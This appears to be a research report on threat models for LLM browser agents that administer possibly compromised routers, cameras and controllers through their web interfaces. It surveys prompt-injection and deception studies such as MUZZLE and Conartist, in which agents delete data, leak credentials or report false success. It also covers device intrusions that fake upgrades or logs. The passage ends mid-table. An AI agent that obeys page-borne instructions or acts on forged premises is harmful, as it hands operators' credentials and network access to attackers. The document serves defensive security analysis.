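# Threat models for LLM agents that administer compromised devices through their web interfaces

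## Device web interfaces, browser agents and how the two meet

Routers, security cameras, storage boxes, printers and many industrial controllers run a small web server. An administrator enters the device's address in a browser, logs in, and changes settings on the pages it sends back, which make up its web management interface. Until recently, a person had to read and operate these pages, but a browser agent can now do both. A browser agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM) reads web pages and chooses clicks, typing and navigation to complete a task.

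The agent learns about the device almost entirely from pages that the device produces. An attacker who has taken control of the device also controls those pages, and can use them to mislead the agent about what the settings are, what each button does, and whether a change went through. A threat model for this setting states what such an attacker could gain and which other parts of the system must stay out of the attacker's reach. Few researchers have run experiments on this exact case. Most measurements come from agents on shopping sites and other ordinary websites, so applying them to devices requires some care.

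### Why the work is still manual

A lightweight web server on the device passes each request to scripts or compiled programs in the firmware, which read or write the configuration. Anyone who can reach the device can open some pages, such as the login form. The rest require a valid login. They include the pages relevant to this report, which control network settings, user accounts, firmware updates and the administrator's password.

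A web interface is a cheap way for a manufacturer to make a product configurable. Any laptop already has a browser, and a buyer setting up one camera can manage a few menus. An application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that other programs can call, mostly benefits customers with many devices. Larger network equipment usually has an API, or at least a command line. Much other equipment has neither, and APIs differ between manufacturers.

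*AI Browser Agents in Cyber Defence* (Mosciatti, 2026), a master's thesis at the Eastern Switzerland University of Applied Sciences, starts from this situation. It covers office IT, operational technology (the systems that run physical processes) and the Internet of Things (IoT). Password rotation (replacing passwords on a schedule or after a suspected leak) and configuration hardening (switching off services and default accounts that the operator doesn't need) are routine tasks that matter for security. Without a common API, Mosciatti writes, they remain "largely manual and unscalable".

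The best evidence on why scripts that replay clicks fail comes from public websites. Between September 2024 and February 2025, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, opened accounts on 111 top-ranked sites and worked through the password change and password reset on each. No two sites had the same process, and none offered an API for it. The change form was two to six steps deep in the account menus, under labels as different as "Authentication" and "Edit Profile". A draft web standard gives sites a fixed address that forwards to the password form, so that a program doesn't have to search for it. Six of the 111 sites supported the standard, and only one of those forwarded straight to the form for changing a password. HTML also lets a site label its fields as current or new password, but only 9 of the 111 did so correctly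 throughout. Other sites had field names like "ooui-php-1", or names that changed from one page load to the next.

Dashlane, a password manager company, launched a one-click password changer in 2014 and reworked it in 2021. It dropped the feature in 2022 because, as Krause and colleagues quote the company, the feature was "prone to breaking as sites changed" their forms.

The study did not cover devices, so how far its findings apply to them is a matter of judgement. On some sites the researchers ran into CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) and requests for a code sent by e-mail, but a camera's login page rarely demands either. A device's pages also tend to change only when its firmware does, so a script for one model may last for years. The variety of devices looks like the bigger obstacle, because someone has to write and test a script for every make and model, including old models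 with only a few units still in use.

Two smaller findings also apply to automated password rotation. Of 96 sites, 18 gave no visible confirmation after a password change. One site asked for the current password only after the researchers had confirmed the change, when their password manager had already replaced the old entry, so they could not finish and had to reset the password to get back in. The same failure on a controller in a locked cabinet may require a factory reset by hand.

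### How a browser agent works

A browser agent doesn't need a separate script for each device model, because it works out each step from the open page. The software around the language model captures the page as an observation, which can be the HTML source, a screenshot, an accessibility tree (the outline of headings, fields and buttons that browsers prepare for screen readers), or a mixture of these. The language model receives this observation with the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes out some reasoning and a next action. Ordinary code parses the action and carries it out in the browser. The software then captures the updated page, and the loop continues until the language model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a step limit.

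In symbols:

a_t = Π(s_t, T, H_t)

Here a_t is the action at step t, Π is the model acting as a decision rule, s_t is the current observation, T is the task and H_t is the history. The notation adapts that of *EIA* (2024) and *AdvAgent* (2024), two papers on attacks against web agents, in which the history holds only earlier actions. Here H_t also holds earlier observations, as in *Read More, Think More* (2026), a paper on how much of a page an agent should see. In both attack papers, an action has three parts: an operation such as clicking or typing, the page element it applies to, and a value if needed. To enter a new password, the agent must therefore pick the right field, and nearly all its evidence about which field that is comes from s_t and H_t.

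H_t is rarely complete, because web pages are long and several together can exceed what a model accepts as input. The agents in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, therefore keep only the latest page and the model's own earlier responses. A false statement on the page at step 3 drops out of the record at step 4 unless the model repeated it in its reasoning, in which case it stays in the model's own words.

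*Read More, Think More* also separates the true state of the environment from the observation, which is a function of that state. For a router, the state is the configuration in its memory and the observation is a web page describing it. On an uncompromised router, the page reflects the configuration, barring bugs. An attacker who controls the router can make it show any page, regardless of the actual configuration.

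### Instructions and page text in one context

The model receives everything inside the brackets of the formula as one input, its context. This includes the operator's request to change a password and any sentence on the device's status page, which arrives either as text or as pixels that the model reads as text. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mixing as the property that attackers exploit, because the agent has no reliable mechanism for treating the operator's request as an instruction and the page's content as data. Developers can label page content as untrusted, and training can make a model more likely to heed the label, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

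An indirect prompt injection is text or an image that the agent reads in outside content and the model treats as instructions. (In a direct injection, the attacker tampers with the user's own request.) Wang and colleagues measured indirect injections in a working replica of an online shop, using two agent systems, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reached its stated goal, ranged from 41.67% to 68.59%. Those models are more than a year old, and a shop differs from a router's settings page, so the figures show that the weakness is real but are weak evidence of its size on devices today.

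An injection is useful to an attacker because of the agent's authority. The agent holds valid logins and often sits on a management network that the attacker cannot otherwise reach. A subverted browser agent is a good example of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. When the agent sends a second device a request to change a setting, the device has no basis for rejecting the request, because the password is correct and the session is genuine.

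### An agent that rotates device passwords

Mosciatti's thesis comes closest to this setting. The system, whose project partner was the Cyber Defence Campus in Zürich, divides the job among agents that run in sequence: one logs in, one changes the configuration and one validates the result. Each has an isolated context and limited privileges, so text that the login agent has read need not reach the agent that changes the password. Dedicated tools handle the credentials. In the test, the system rotated the password on all 12 IoT applications, which varied in layout and password-change workflow, in an average of 154.2 ± 8.1 seconds and at a cost of USD 0.11 ± 0.01 per rotation. This success does not establish how well the separation of roles holds up against a hostile device.

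Success on all 12 applications is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the applications were a random sample of device interfaces, which they probably weren't, a system with a true failure rate of 22% would succeed on all 12 about one time in twenty. Mosciatti based the design on a systematic threat analysis and matched mitigations to the threats. However, the evaluation measured performance, and the published results include no attack success rate, so they can't show how the system behaves when a device returns false information.

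The phrase "tools for credentials" can cover quite different designs. In the strict sense, a credential tool is software that fills a password into a page without showing it to the model. Browser Use, a widely used agent framework, has safeguards of this type. According to *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), it can keep sensitive values from going directly to the LLM and limit the domains where they are available. In the multi-agent web system in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), an LLM agent called the credential manager enters all the passwords. It is prompted to type the credential into the field with a fill command and never to pass it to another agent. Because the model has to write the password as an argument to that command, secrecy depends on the model following its prompt, whereas Browser Use relies on code. Mosciatti's "dedicated tools" sound more like the stricter design.

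### Password changers for consumers

Some browsers can also change passwords automatically, though for websites rather than devices. Chrome can offer to replace a password exposed in a public data breach. According to Google's *Optimizations for Automated Password Change*, the feature navigates the site, fills in the change form with a strong new password and saves it to the user's account. This happens in the background, and the user can cancel it while it runs. Google asks site owners to support the same fixed address and field labels that Krause and colleagues rarely found. According to Google's help page *Automated password change*, the feature is available only to adults in the United States and works on a limited number of English-language websites. The data that the service processes includes the page's address, title and content.

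*Automated Password Change Using a Large Language Model for Website Navigation* (Scheuss, Villalta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar flow in which the LLM navigates the site and verifies that the form went through. In a test version of Chrome, Android Authority found an experiment that lets Google's Gemini model handle weak and reused passwords as well as leaked ones.

On June 8, Apple (2026) announced a counterpart, a feature of its Passwords app that would use Safari to sign in to websites and upgrade weak or compromised passwords after a single tap. Two reviewers who tried it before release had poor results, which Tsai (2026) collected in *Agentic Password Updates*. Dan Moren got 5 of 18 passwords updated in July, and Jason Snell put the success rate at about 8% in September. That month, Apple left the feature out of the first version of iOS 27 and promised it for a later one (MacRumors,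 *Two iOS 27 Features Won't Be Ready for Monday's Launch*, 2026).

These rates don't contradict Mosciatti's, because public sites have second factors and bot detection, while a device on a private network usually requires only a password. Still, anyone planning to run an agent on a large and varied fleet should plan for failures unrelated to an attacker.

### The threat model, and a fleet of 200 devices

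A threat model specifies the assets to protect, the attacker's powers and goals, and the trusted components, which the analysis assumes the attacker cannot alter. Its conclusions may change if the trusted components change. Wang and colleagues let their attacker write product reviews, ratings and seller descriptions. They assume that the shop is neutral and that the attacker cannot modify its infrastructure, reasoning that no real reviewer or seller could rewrite the page at will. That assumption is sensible for a shop, but an attacker who has compromised a device can rewrite the pages it serves. A defence that did well in the shop may have depended on parts of the page that the attacker there could not change.

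An operator might manage 200 devices from several makers: routers, cameras and some industrial controllers. A vault stores the administrator password for each. Once a quarter, a browser agent works through the list. It opens a device's management page, logs in, finds the password form, and submits the old password and a new one. Then it logs in with the new password to check that it works, and the vault stores the result. At Mosciatti's averages, handling the devices one after another takes a little over eight and a half hours and costs USD 22.

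One of the 200 devices, say a camera, is compromised. An attacker controls the pages it serves and possibly its firmware, and the operator doesn't know. The other 199 work normally.

The assets include the 200 passwords, the settings of every device, the physical processes behind the controllers, and an accurate record of which passwords have changed. They also include anything else the agent can reach, which can easily grow. For example, 9to5Mac reported that Apple's agent asks for temporary access to one-time codes in Messages or Mail when an account uses them, so the software that handles the password can also reach the second factor. The attacker starts with one camera, no access to the vault, and perhaps no network route to the other devices. The attacker may want to steal the other devices' passwords, change a setting on one of them, make a rotation fail or only appear to succeed, or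 control the agent for some other purpose. The components trusted initially are the vault, the browser, the code that runs the loop, the LLM, and the operator's instructions.

Ordinary failures make a compromised camera harder for the operator to notice. If 5% of password rotations fail for reasons unrelated to an attack, the morning report lists about ten devices, and a camera that the attacker has kept on its old password appears among them. The attacker can also make the camera accept the new password during the check while keeping the old one valid, so that the camera doesn't appear in the report.

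## What an attacker who controls the device can do and wants

An attacker needs deep control of a camera to make it accept a new password while keeping the old one valid, and many attackers have less. Attackers can have four degrees of control: text stored in an otherwise unaltered interface, interception of unencrypted traffic, an altered web front end, and full control of the firmware. The first two leave the device working as its manufacturer intended, so only the last two make it a compromised device.

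Attackers have plenty of ways in. Liu, Zheng and colleagues, in *EAGLEYE*, searched 13 commercial IoT devices for web interfaces missing from the manuals. They found 79, along with 29 previously unknown vulnerabilities that included backdoors. In October 2026 the FBI and the Secret Service warned that a single campaign to harvest credentials had compromised 86,644 Fortinet firewalls, according to Paganini (2026), in *FortiBleed hit 86,000 firewalls by exploiting something nobody can patch away*. Three months earlier, government agencies from several countries had urged device owners to act against Russian state exploitation of vulnerable routers, in IC3's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026). (IC3 is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.)

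### Text stored in an honest interface

A laptop that joins a network usually sends its hostname to the router, which lists it on its page of connected clients. A failed login may leave the attempted username in a log. Anyone who can reach the device can therefore put a few words on a management page without knowing a password, but all the page's labels, forms and status messages remain genuine. The attacker can't see the page or the agent's response to it unless the agent does something visible from outside, such as opening an address in the text.

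On ordinary websites, an attacker can redirect an agent with a little text. The attacker in *WebTrap* (2026) can write only where ordinary users can. The attack sets three traps along the agent's route, each leading to the next, and then returns the agent to its original task. It achieved the attacker's goal in 66.67% of runs on one set of long web tasks and 77.78% on another. It would probably do worse on a router, which has few places to write text and often truncates what is written. An agent that only rotates passwords may also never open the client list, and so would not see text planted there.

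Stored text can also run as code. If the firmware inserts a hostname into the page without escaping it, the browser runs any code in the hostname (cross-site scripting, or XSS), and the attacker can rewrite the page in that session. The flaws found in the 13 IoT devices included XSS.

### Interception of unencrypted traffic

Some devices still serve their management pages over plain HTTP. An attacker between the agent and such a device can read all the traffic, including the administrator's password and the session cookie. The attacker can also rewrite traffic in both directions. For example, the attacker can change a setting the agent submits, so that the device stores a different value, and then alter the confirmation page to show the value the agent sent.

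Many devices use self-signed certificates, which trigger a browser warning. If the operator has set up the agent to click past that warning, the attacker can offer a different self-signed certificate and read the traffic despite HTTPS.

The device still holds its true configuration and will report it over any connection the attacker can't alter. But the attacker may get around this by logging in with the captured password and changing the device directly.

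An attacker who controls a router is in this position for every device whose traffic the router carries. According to The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026), the incident response firm Sygnia found that a group it calls Fire Ant had captured traffic from several Cisco devices and uploaded it to outside servers.

### An altered web front end

In 2023, a company looked into complaints about slow logins on its Citrix NetScaler, an appliance through which remote staff reach an internal network. It found a script that attackers had added to the genuine login page. As Dwyer and Emerson of IBM recount in *X-Force uncovers global NetScaler Gateway credential harvesting campaign*, the script loaded more code from the attackers' server and attached it to the "Log On" button, so that clicking the button sent the attackers the user's username and password.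 The researchers found altered login pages at almost 600 addresses.

Attackers have also stolen passwords from Ivanti's Connect Secure appliances, which do a similar job. MITRE ATT&CK (2024), a public catalogue of attack techniques and tools, lists WARPWIRE, a password-stealing script that attackers embedded in a legitimate file on the appliance. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) describes a later tool, DRYHOOK, which changed the appliance's login-checking code and recorded only credentials that had worked. Because this happened after the browser had submitted the form, attackers did not need to change the login page.

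The altered NetScaler page was the login page for VPN users, and DRYHOOK recorded the credentials of anyone who signed in successfully. Neither report shows that the attackers captured an administrator's password. But the technique would work equally well on an administrator's login page, including when an agent submits the password as a person would.

Wolfram and colleagues at the security firm Mandiant also describe a fake upgrade. When an administrator tried to upgrade an infected Ivanti appliance, malware called PHASEJAM blocked the installer and displayed a progress page with 13 steps, adding dots at intervals to mimic a running process. It copied the version file from the new package, so the appliance reported the new version while running the old one. It then recalculated the file's checksum and added it to the list used by Ivanti's integrity checker. An agent told to upgrade the appliance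 and confirm the version number would have reported success.

An attacker who controls only the web pages may have limited control of the device. In its default configuration, a NetScaler rebuilds the folder that holds these pages when it starts up, so a restart removes the altered login page and the evidence of the change. A command line or API that the attacker hasn't touched would still report the true settings. In practice, though, an attacker who can edit a device's web files can often run commands on it too. PHASEJAM already goes beyond the front end by forging a version file.

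### Full firmware control

An attacker who controls the firmware can falsify every report the device makes, including those outside the web interface. Fire Ant altered how the Cisco routers ran their "show" commands, so that administrators who inspected the configuration didn't see the group's tunnel. Another component blocked outgoing log messages unless they contained a particular word. A different group made a change in memory on some Cisco firewalls that suppressed four types of log message. Cisco's guide to detecting the intrusions explains that this change doesn't appear in the running configuration.

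Checking what the web interface shows by logging in to the same device over SSH, the usual protocol for a remote command line, offers little protection because the compromised device controls both channels. Independent verification requires a channel that the device does not control. For a firewall rule, this could mean sending test traffic from another machine.

Upgrading may not remove the attacker either. Another piece of malware from the Ivanti intrusions, SPAWNANT, let the real upgrade proceed and copied itself into the new version. It then updated the checksums of the files it had changed and signed the checksum list with a new key.

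Broad forgery is hard to do without mistakes. Investigators discovered Fire Ant because one router had a working tunnel interface that nothing in its configuration or change history explained. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, warned that intruders could deceive Ivanti's integrity checker. In the later campaign, however, the same tool helped Ivanti and its customers discover the compromise. On the NetScaler, slow logins led to the script's discovery. An agent that only checks whether its own task succeeded would likely miss such clues.

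### A hostile page at the correct address

Browsers distinguish sites by origin, the combination of scheme (such as HTTPS), host and port. Password managers generally check a site's address against the saved one before filling in a password, which defeats many imitations. WatchGuard's *Ongoing Widespread Credential Harvesting Campaign Targets VPN Providers* describes an imitation that this check would catch, a look-alike domain that offered a fake version of the company's VPN software.

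The compromised camera passes that check because its address is the one in the operator's inventory. Its certificate is also genuine, since the camera holds its own private key. An origin identifies where a page came from, not who wrote the code in it. On the NetScaler, the attackers' script ran with the full authority of the real login page. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) examines the same weakness on websites, where advertising and analytics scripts share an origin with the site's own code and can reach the same tools that the page offers to agents.

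When an attacker fully controls the device, the agent has no trustworthy part of the page to check the rest against. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker chooses all of s_t and, over several steps, fills much of H_t. The attacker can swap the labels on the "current password" and "new password" fields, display a confirmation for a change that never happened, or show an error page that reports an expired session and requests another login. *LoginTrap*, a 2026 paper, studies injected login prompts. Even a request that the browser sends exactly as the agent intended may do something else, because the firmware determines what each request does.

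The attacker can also show different pages to different visitors. WatchGuard's look-alike site displayed harmless information to people who typed its address and the fake download to those who came from a search engine. A compromised camera could show accurate pages to a suspicious administrator and false ones to the agent, which is easy to recognise if it visits every quarter and clicks faster than a person would.

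The attacker sees only what the browser sends to the camera, so the operator's instructions, the model's reasoning and the contents of the vault stay hidden unless the agent types them into a page. The attacker also can't use the camera to forge the web pages of the other 199 devices without intercepting their traffic.

### Attackers in published models

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies six published attacks on web agents by the attacker's role. A malicious user can post comments or upload images. A website owner can change anything on a page, and this role includes anyone who compromises the site.

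In two of the attacks, the attacker is clearly a malicious user. VWA-Adv alters a product image so that captioning software produces a hidden instruction, while WASP places instructions in forum posts and issue reports. In three others, the attacker is the owner. EIA adds a nearly invisible page element that collects personal data, Pop-up adds windows for the agent to click, and WebInject changes individual pixels. The summary table attributes the remaining attack, VPI, to a malicious user, but the description attributes it to the owner. The highest reported success rates, all measured on websites, range from 67% for VWA-Adv to 100% for VPI.

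The attacker who controls the camera has the powers of an owner. But the owners in this catalogue mostly add something to a working page to make the agent act for them. An attacker who controls a device can leave the agent's goal alone and change what the page means, which requires no instruction and is therefore harder to detect. Of the 991 malicious text samples in *WAInjectBench*, 390 contain no explicit instruction, and the detectors largely failed on attacks of that type.

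Other models differ in how much of the web they treat as hostile. In *SPIDES* (2026), a paper on controlling how information flows through browser agents, the attacker may run an entire website, such as a phishing site. The trusted components are the user, the browser, the agent's software and tools, and the LLM with its provider. *SPIDES* makes the worst-case assumption that once untrusted content reaches the LLM, the attacker chooses its response. That assumption carries over well to a hostile device. The phishing case differs in that the agent should not be on the site at all, whereas a device administrator has to send the agent to the camera.

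*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) relies on a list of web domains that the user has approved. Its threat model covers attackers who write forum posts, e-mails and reviews, but explicitly excludes attacks on the approved sources themselves. An operator would surely put the fleet's own devices on that list, so the threat model excludes the compromised camera. *Secure-CUA* (2026) also separates trusted from untrusted parts of each observation, but for a compromised camera the trusted part would have to be empty. The attacker in *From Monoliths to Swarms* is a remote web adversary without access to the user's computer, browser profile or proxy. The camera's attacker also lacks this access at the outset, but has a foothold inside the operator's network.

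*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* criticises earlier threat models for concentrating on prompt injection and overlooking web deception originally designed for people. Its taxonomy covers 20 attacks of both kinds. The researchers implemented 18 of them and found that 10 older web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once untrusted page content can influence an agent. They reproduced 14 of the 20 on four major LLMs from several vendors. They describe the agent as a confused deputy that can't distinguish steps of its task from a traditional web attack.

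That description fits a compromised device better than a model based on injection alone does, though some classic attacks apply differently. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) lists clickjacking, phishing and typosquatting as old attacks that return against agents. Typosquatting relies on misspelled addresses, so it is irrelevant when the address is right. Phishing becomes a fake login form on the real site. Clickjacking, in which a hidden element receives a click meant for a visible one, is unnecessary when the attacker can change what the visible button does.

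### What the agent adds to control of the device

For an attacker who owns the camera, the agent is worth attacking only for the marginal gain, meaning what the attacker obtains through it beyond what control of the device already gives. The attacker can already change the camera's settings directly. Intruders did this on Ivanti appliances in 2024 to avoid detection and try to keep their access, according to Mandiant. The attacker can also get the camera's password without tricking the agent, because the agent has to send it to the camera to log in.

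Some devices already give an attacker valuable data or access without an agent. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (Liebl, Lathrop and colleagues, 2024) lists user databases, cryptographic keys and event logs among the data that such devices hold, and notes that some log passwords. The Ivanti attackers used a directory service account configured on the appliance to reach other machines, including the servers that manage the organisation's Windows accounts. Cameras rarely store anything that gives so much access. An agent may therefore add most to an attacker's gains on devices like these, which administrators worry about least.

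The attacker may want **other devices' credentials**. If all 200 devices share one password, the attacker gets it the next time the agent logs in to the compromised camera, without having to deceive the agent. If the passwords are separate, the attacker has to use the camera's web page to get the agent to fetch or reveal another one. That is easy if the operator pasted the whole list into the task, and much harder if the vault releases only the password for the current device.

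**Authority elsewhere on the network.** Browsers' same-origin policy normally stops a page from reading or controlling pages from another origin. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents early in 2026. In four, at least in some modes, the agent read content from other origins that a page had embedded in a frame. They demonstrated the full theft in ChatGPT Atlas, where the agent, asked to summarise a page, copied the embedded content into a form that sent it to the attacker.

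On a management network, the frame could contain the router's settings page. The attack would also require the router to permit framing, as old firmware may well do, and the browser to send the router's login cookie with the framed page. Google's browser limits its agent to origins related to the task, but if the task is to rotate the passwords on 200 devices, all 200 are related unless the operator starts a separate task for each one.

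An attacker can also use the agent to grant access outside its task. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text on a page led browser agents to open a request and submit "Approve access" in the signed-in user's session. This happened in all 70 attack runs in one set of results. The agents were working in a web application, but many network controllers and cloud consoles have similar approval buttons.

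**Operator data.** The agent may hold site names, device inventories, earlier conversations or open mail. The same paper describes a case in which a comment on a public web page led an agent to read a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it back. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks that leaked data from one site to another in several agentic browsers. *Mind the Web* (2025) tested nine kinds of attack on four web agents, including one that switched on the camera on the user's own computer.

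**Persistence after clean-up.** Malware can survive on the device without an agent's help, as SPAWNANT did. According to what appears to be a copy of an official report on Fixed Intel, other malware stayed on a Cisco firewall after it was patched in 2025 and let intruders back in the following March. Through an agent, the attacker can also make changes elsewhere that would remain if the camera were replaced, such as a new account on the router or an approval in the cloud console. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found the preconditions for poisoning an agent's chat memory, which would let a false statement influence later tasks even after the camera was gone.

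An attacker who controls the device can give false assurance that a task succeeded. PHASEJAM's progress page would have deceived a person watching it too, but an agent also records such a page's claim as "upgraded" or "password changed", and operators and other software then rely on that record without checking the device. Across 200 devices, few people will reread the individual runs.

Recent intrusions suggest which of these gains attackers would value most. Sygnia's director of incident response told Cybersecurity Dive that Fire Ant had collected traffic and administrators' credentials, mapped trusted relationships, set up several ways to keep access, and manipulated evidence, all consistent with long-term espionage. Such an attacker would prefer an agent that keeps finishing its work and reporting no problems, while extortionists or saboteurs might want the agent to fail visibly.

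### Four goals at each degree of control

An attacker who controls the device may have four goals. The first is credential theft. The second is misdirected configuration, in which the attacker uses the page to deceive an agent acting in good faith into changing the wrong setting or device, or entering the wrong value. The third is process disruption, which means stopping or corrupting the administrative task or the physical process that the device controls. The fourth is agent subversion, which means making the agent pursue the attacker's goal, or reason from the attacker's premises, instead of the operator's.

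| Attacker's control | Credential theft | Misdirected configuration | Process disruption | Agent subversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Only if the text persuades the agent to reveal a password | Text can suggest a wrong value or device, but the real labels remain | Text can distract the agent or make it stop | Possible through a short injection |
| Interception of unencrypted traffic | Reads passwords and session cookies in transit | Can alter both the request and the confirmation | Can block or corrupt the session | Can insert an injection of any length |
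| Altered web front end | Captures passwords entered on its pages | Can falsify labels, forms and results | Can show false errors or fake a completed upgrade | Controls all text and images on the page |
| Full firmware control | Captures every password the device receives | Can also falsify the command line, logs and API | Can also act directly on a process the device controls | Can support an injection with matching false evidence from other channels |

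In every row, to reach other devices' passwords or settings, the attacker must also get the agent to carry the effect to those devices. Attackers can also disrupt industrial controllers through malware in the controllers' web pages, which can run in the browser of whoever opens them.

The degrees of control also take different amounts of effort. Full firmware control may require an unknown vulnerability and weeks of work on one product line, while a hostile hostname requires only permission to join the network. The weakest attacker in the table may therefore be the most common, and even after an operator removes every compromised device, the remaining devices' pages will still display text that strangers can write.

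## How page content misleads or takes over the agent

The model's observation can include text that outsiders control, such as a hostname chosen by a stranger or a settings page rewritten by an intruder. This text can change what the agent does in three ways. An injected instruction replaces the agent's goal. A false fact leaves the goal unchanged but leads the agent to a wrong plan for reaching it. Social pressure, such as an invented prerequisite or an urgent warning, makes a harmful extra step look like part of the task.

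The attacker who controls the camera could try all of these during a single password rotation. Hidden text might tell the agent to open the router's page and add an account. A false heading might label the guest account's form as the administrator's, so that the agent changes the wrong password and reports success. A notice might warn that the camera will lock itself unless the administrator first enters the site's recovery password. The code that runs the loop handles the resulting click or keystroke like any other, because it receives only the action, not the reason for it.

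Attackers often combine the routes. An invented prerequisite, for example, relies on a false fact and usually ends with an instruction. The distinction still matters because a defence against one route may not stop another. A model that ignores every command in page content still has to read the headings on a form, so a false heading can mislead it.

### Injected instructions

An injected instruction does harm only if the agent's software includes it in the observation, the model adopts it as a goal, and the agent pursues that goal for as many steps as the attack needs. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption and completion separately.

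MUZZLE is an automated attacker built from several LLM agents. It records the target agent doing an ordinary task and ranks the page elements the agent read. It puts a placeholder in the most promising element and runs the task again to find where the placeholder lands in the model's context. It then rewrites an injection until the model's next response departs from the task, and only then runs the complete attack. MUZZLE rewrites the injection if the agent ignores it, and moves it to another element if it never reached the model.

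MUZZLE tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, mostly in Browser Use and in some runs in Agent-E, which has separate planning and browsing agents. The targets were sandboxed versions of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classifieds site and a database administration interface. There were five runs for each of 20 combinations of goal, model and agent system, and 44 of the 100 runs produced an attack that reached its goal. One run can include many rewrites of the attack, so 44% is not a success rate per attempt.

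Models differed in how often they completed a goal after adopting it. GPT-4o adopted the goal of deleting the user's forum account in all five runs but completed it in only one. GPT-4.1 adopted it in four and completed all four. Syros and colleagues observed that GPT-4o often returned to its original task partway through, especially before irreversible actions. Changing a device setting looks more routine than deleting an account, so a model may be less likely to stop partway through.

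In the runs closest to device administration, text on the classifieds site sent the agent to the database interface, where it logged in with stored credentials and deleted the table of orders. The attack succeeded in two of five runs. A camera page that sends an agent to the router would follow the same pattern, if the agent could also get the router's password.

None of the tested agents had dedicated defences against injection, and the models are now old. However, MUZZLE's attacker could write only where ordinary users can, mostly in comments and replies, while the camera's attacker has no such limit. Revising the text also makes injections much more effective. On three of the sites, MUZZLE's tailored injections succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for fixed templates from the earlier benchmark WASP. A good score against a fixed list of injections is therefore weak evidence that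 an agent can resist an attacker who adapts.

### False facts

Injection detectors can search for commands addressed to a model or for requests unrelated to the task. A false status line contains neither, and it can be identical to the line an uncompromised device would display.

Suppose an uncompromised camera has remote access switched off, and its page shows "Remote access: off". A compromised camera has remote access switched on, but the attacker serves the same page, with identical HTML, accessibility tree and screenshot. A filter that reads only the page receives the same input from both cameras, so it must either block both pages or allow both. Improving the filter can't fix this, because the page contains nothing that distinguishes the two cameras.

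The attacker doesn't need to persuade the agent, since the agent's job is to read the page and act on it. Suppose the operator's task is to turn off remote access on every camera. The agent reads a false line saying that remote access is already off, concludes that this camera needs no change, and moves on. Its goal and reasoning are sound, but remote access stays on. A more capable model might notice a contradiction, such as a firmware version that doesn't match the menus, but a careful attacker can avoid contradictions by copying the manufacturer's pages and changing one value.

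This also explains why the detectors in *WAInjectBench* did so badly on malicious samples without an explicit instruction. Some of those samples may still contain clues in their wording, but a forged device page need not contain any.

### Prerequisites, warnings and urgency

Models often refuse direct requests to reveal a password or run a destructive command. An attacker can get around this by giving the agent a reason connected with its task. In the MUZZLE experiments, the GPT-4o agent hesitated when text on a page told it directly to leak credentials, but it entered the user's name and password in four of five runs when the attacker presented a fake login page as a step needed to verify the task. The login prompts in *LoginTrap* exploit a similar expectation that a task may require logging in.

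In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker around such reasons. In a preliminary test, their target agent wrote a script that would delete files but refused to run it, judging it dangerous and irrelevant. After the researchers added a false error to the application's log and described the same script in a README file as the necessary repair, the agent ran it.

Conartist automates this in two stages, called pollution and exploitation. Pollution plants a plausible false statement in content the agent will read. Exploitation adds a later step that depends on the statement, so that the attacker's action appears necessary to finish the user's task. If the agent objects, Conartist records the objection and changes the false statement, its location or the timing.

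The main test used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with 576 attack cases across 80 user tasks and up to three attempts per case. A single injected instruction never worked on any of the four models. Conartist succeeded in 32.12% of cases with Qwen3.5-Plus, 22.92% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21.35% with GPT-5.4 and 17.19% with Claude Haiku 5.5. The paper dates from November 2026, and its models are much newer than MUZZLE's. They apparently now resist blunt commands but still act on false premises fairly often.

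Those averages hide large differences between kinds of task. The scenarios that involve changing settings and browsing the web are probably closest to device administration. In the settings scenario, Conartist's success rate ranged from 3.85% with Claude Haiku 5.5 to 17.31% with Qwen3.5-Plus. In the browsing scenario, it never succeeded against GPT-5.4. But in a separate test on a forum's graphical interface, it succeeded in 66.67% of 24 cases with Qwen3.5-Plus and 16.67% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose provider also screened screenshots for injections.

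Agents often investigated suspicious requests before acting, and Conartist learned to exploit these checks. Of its 185 successful attacks on Qwen3.5-Plus, 144 succeeded even though the agent had checked first. In one case, the agent declined to follow a download link for lack of evidence, so the attacker forged an official-looking post that described the link as a mirror. In another, the attacker's target was the link offered for verifying an e-mail, so the agent completed the attack when it opened the link. Sometimes the agent refused only after it had opened sensitive data.

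An agent that doubts something on the camera's page cannot rely on the help page, event log or system status to check it, because the attacker writes those too.

When Conartist had to reuse its methods without knowing the user's task, its success rate fell to 3.65% if the researchers changed the task's objective and to 2.78% if they assigned tasks at random. This weakness gives an operator little protection, because an attacker who has watched one rotation can guess that the next visit has the same purpose and can track the agent's progress by the pages it requests.

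### Text, markup, labels and images

The form in which the agent receives a page determines where an attacker can put a message and whether a person looking at the same page would notice it.

| Channel | Agents that receive it | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Nearly all | The same text |
| Hidden markup, such as comments and invisible elements | Mainly agents that read HTML | Nothing |
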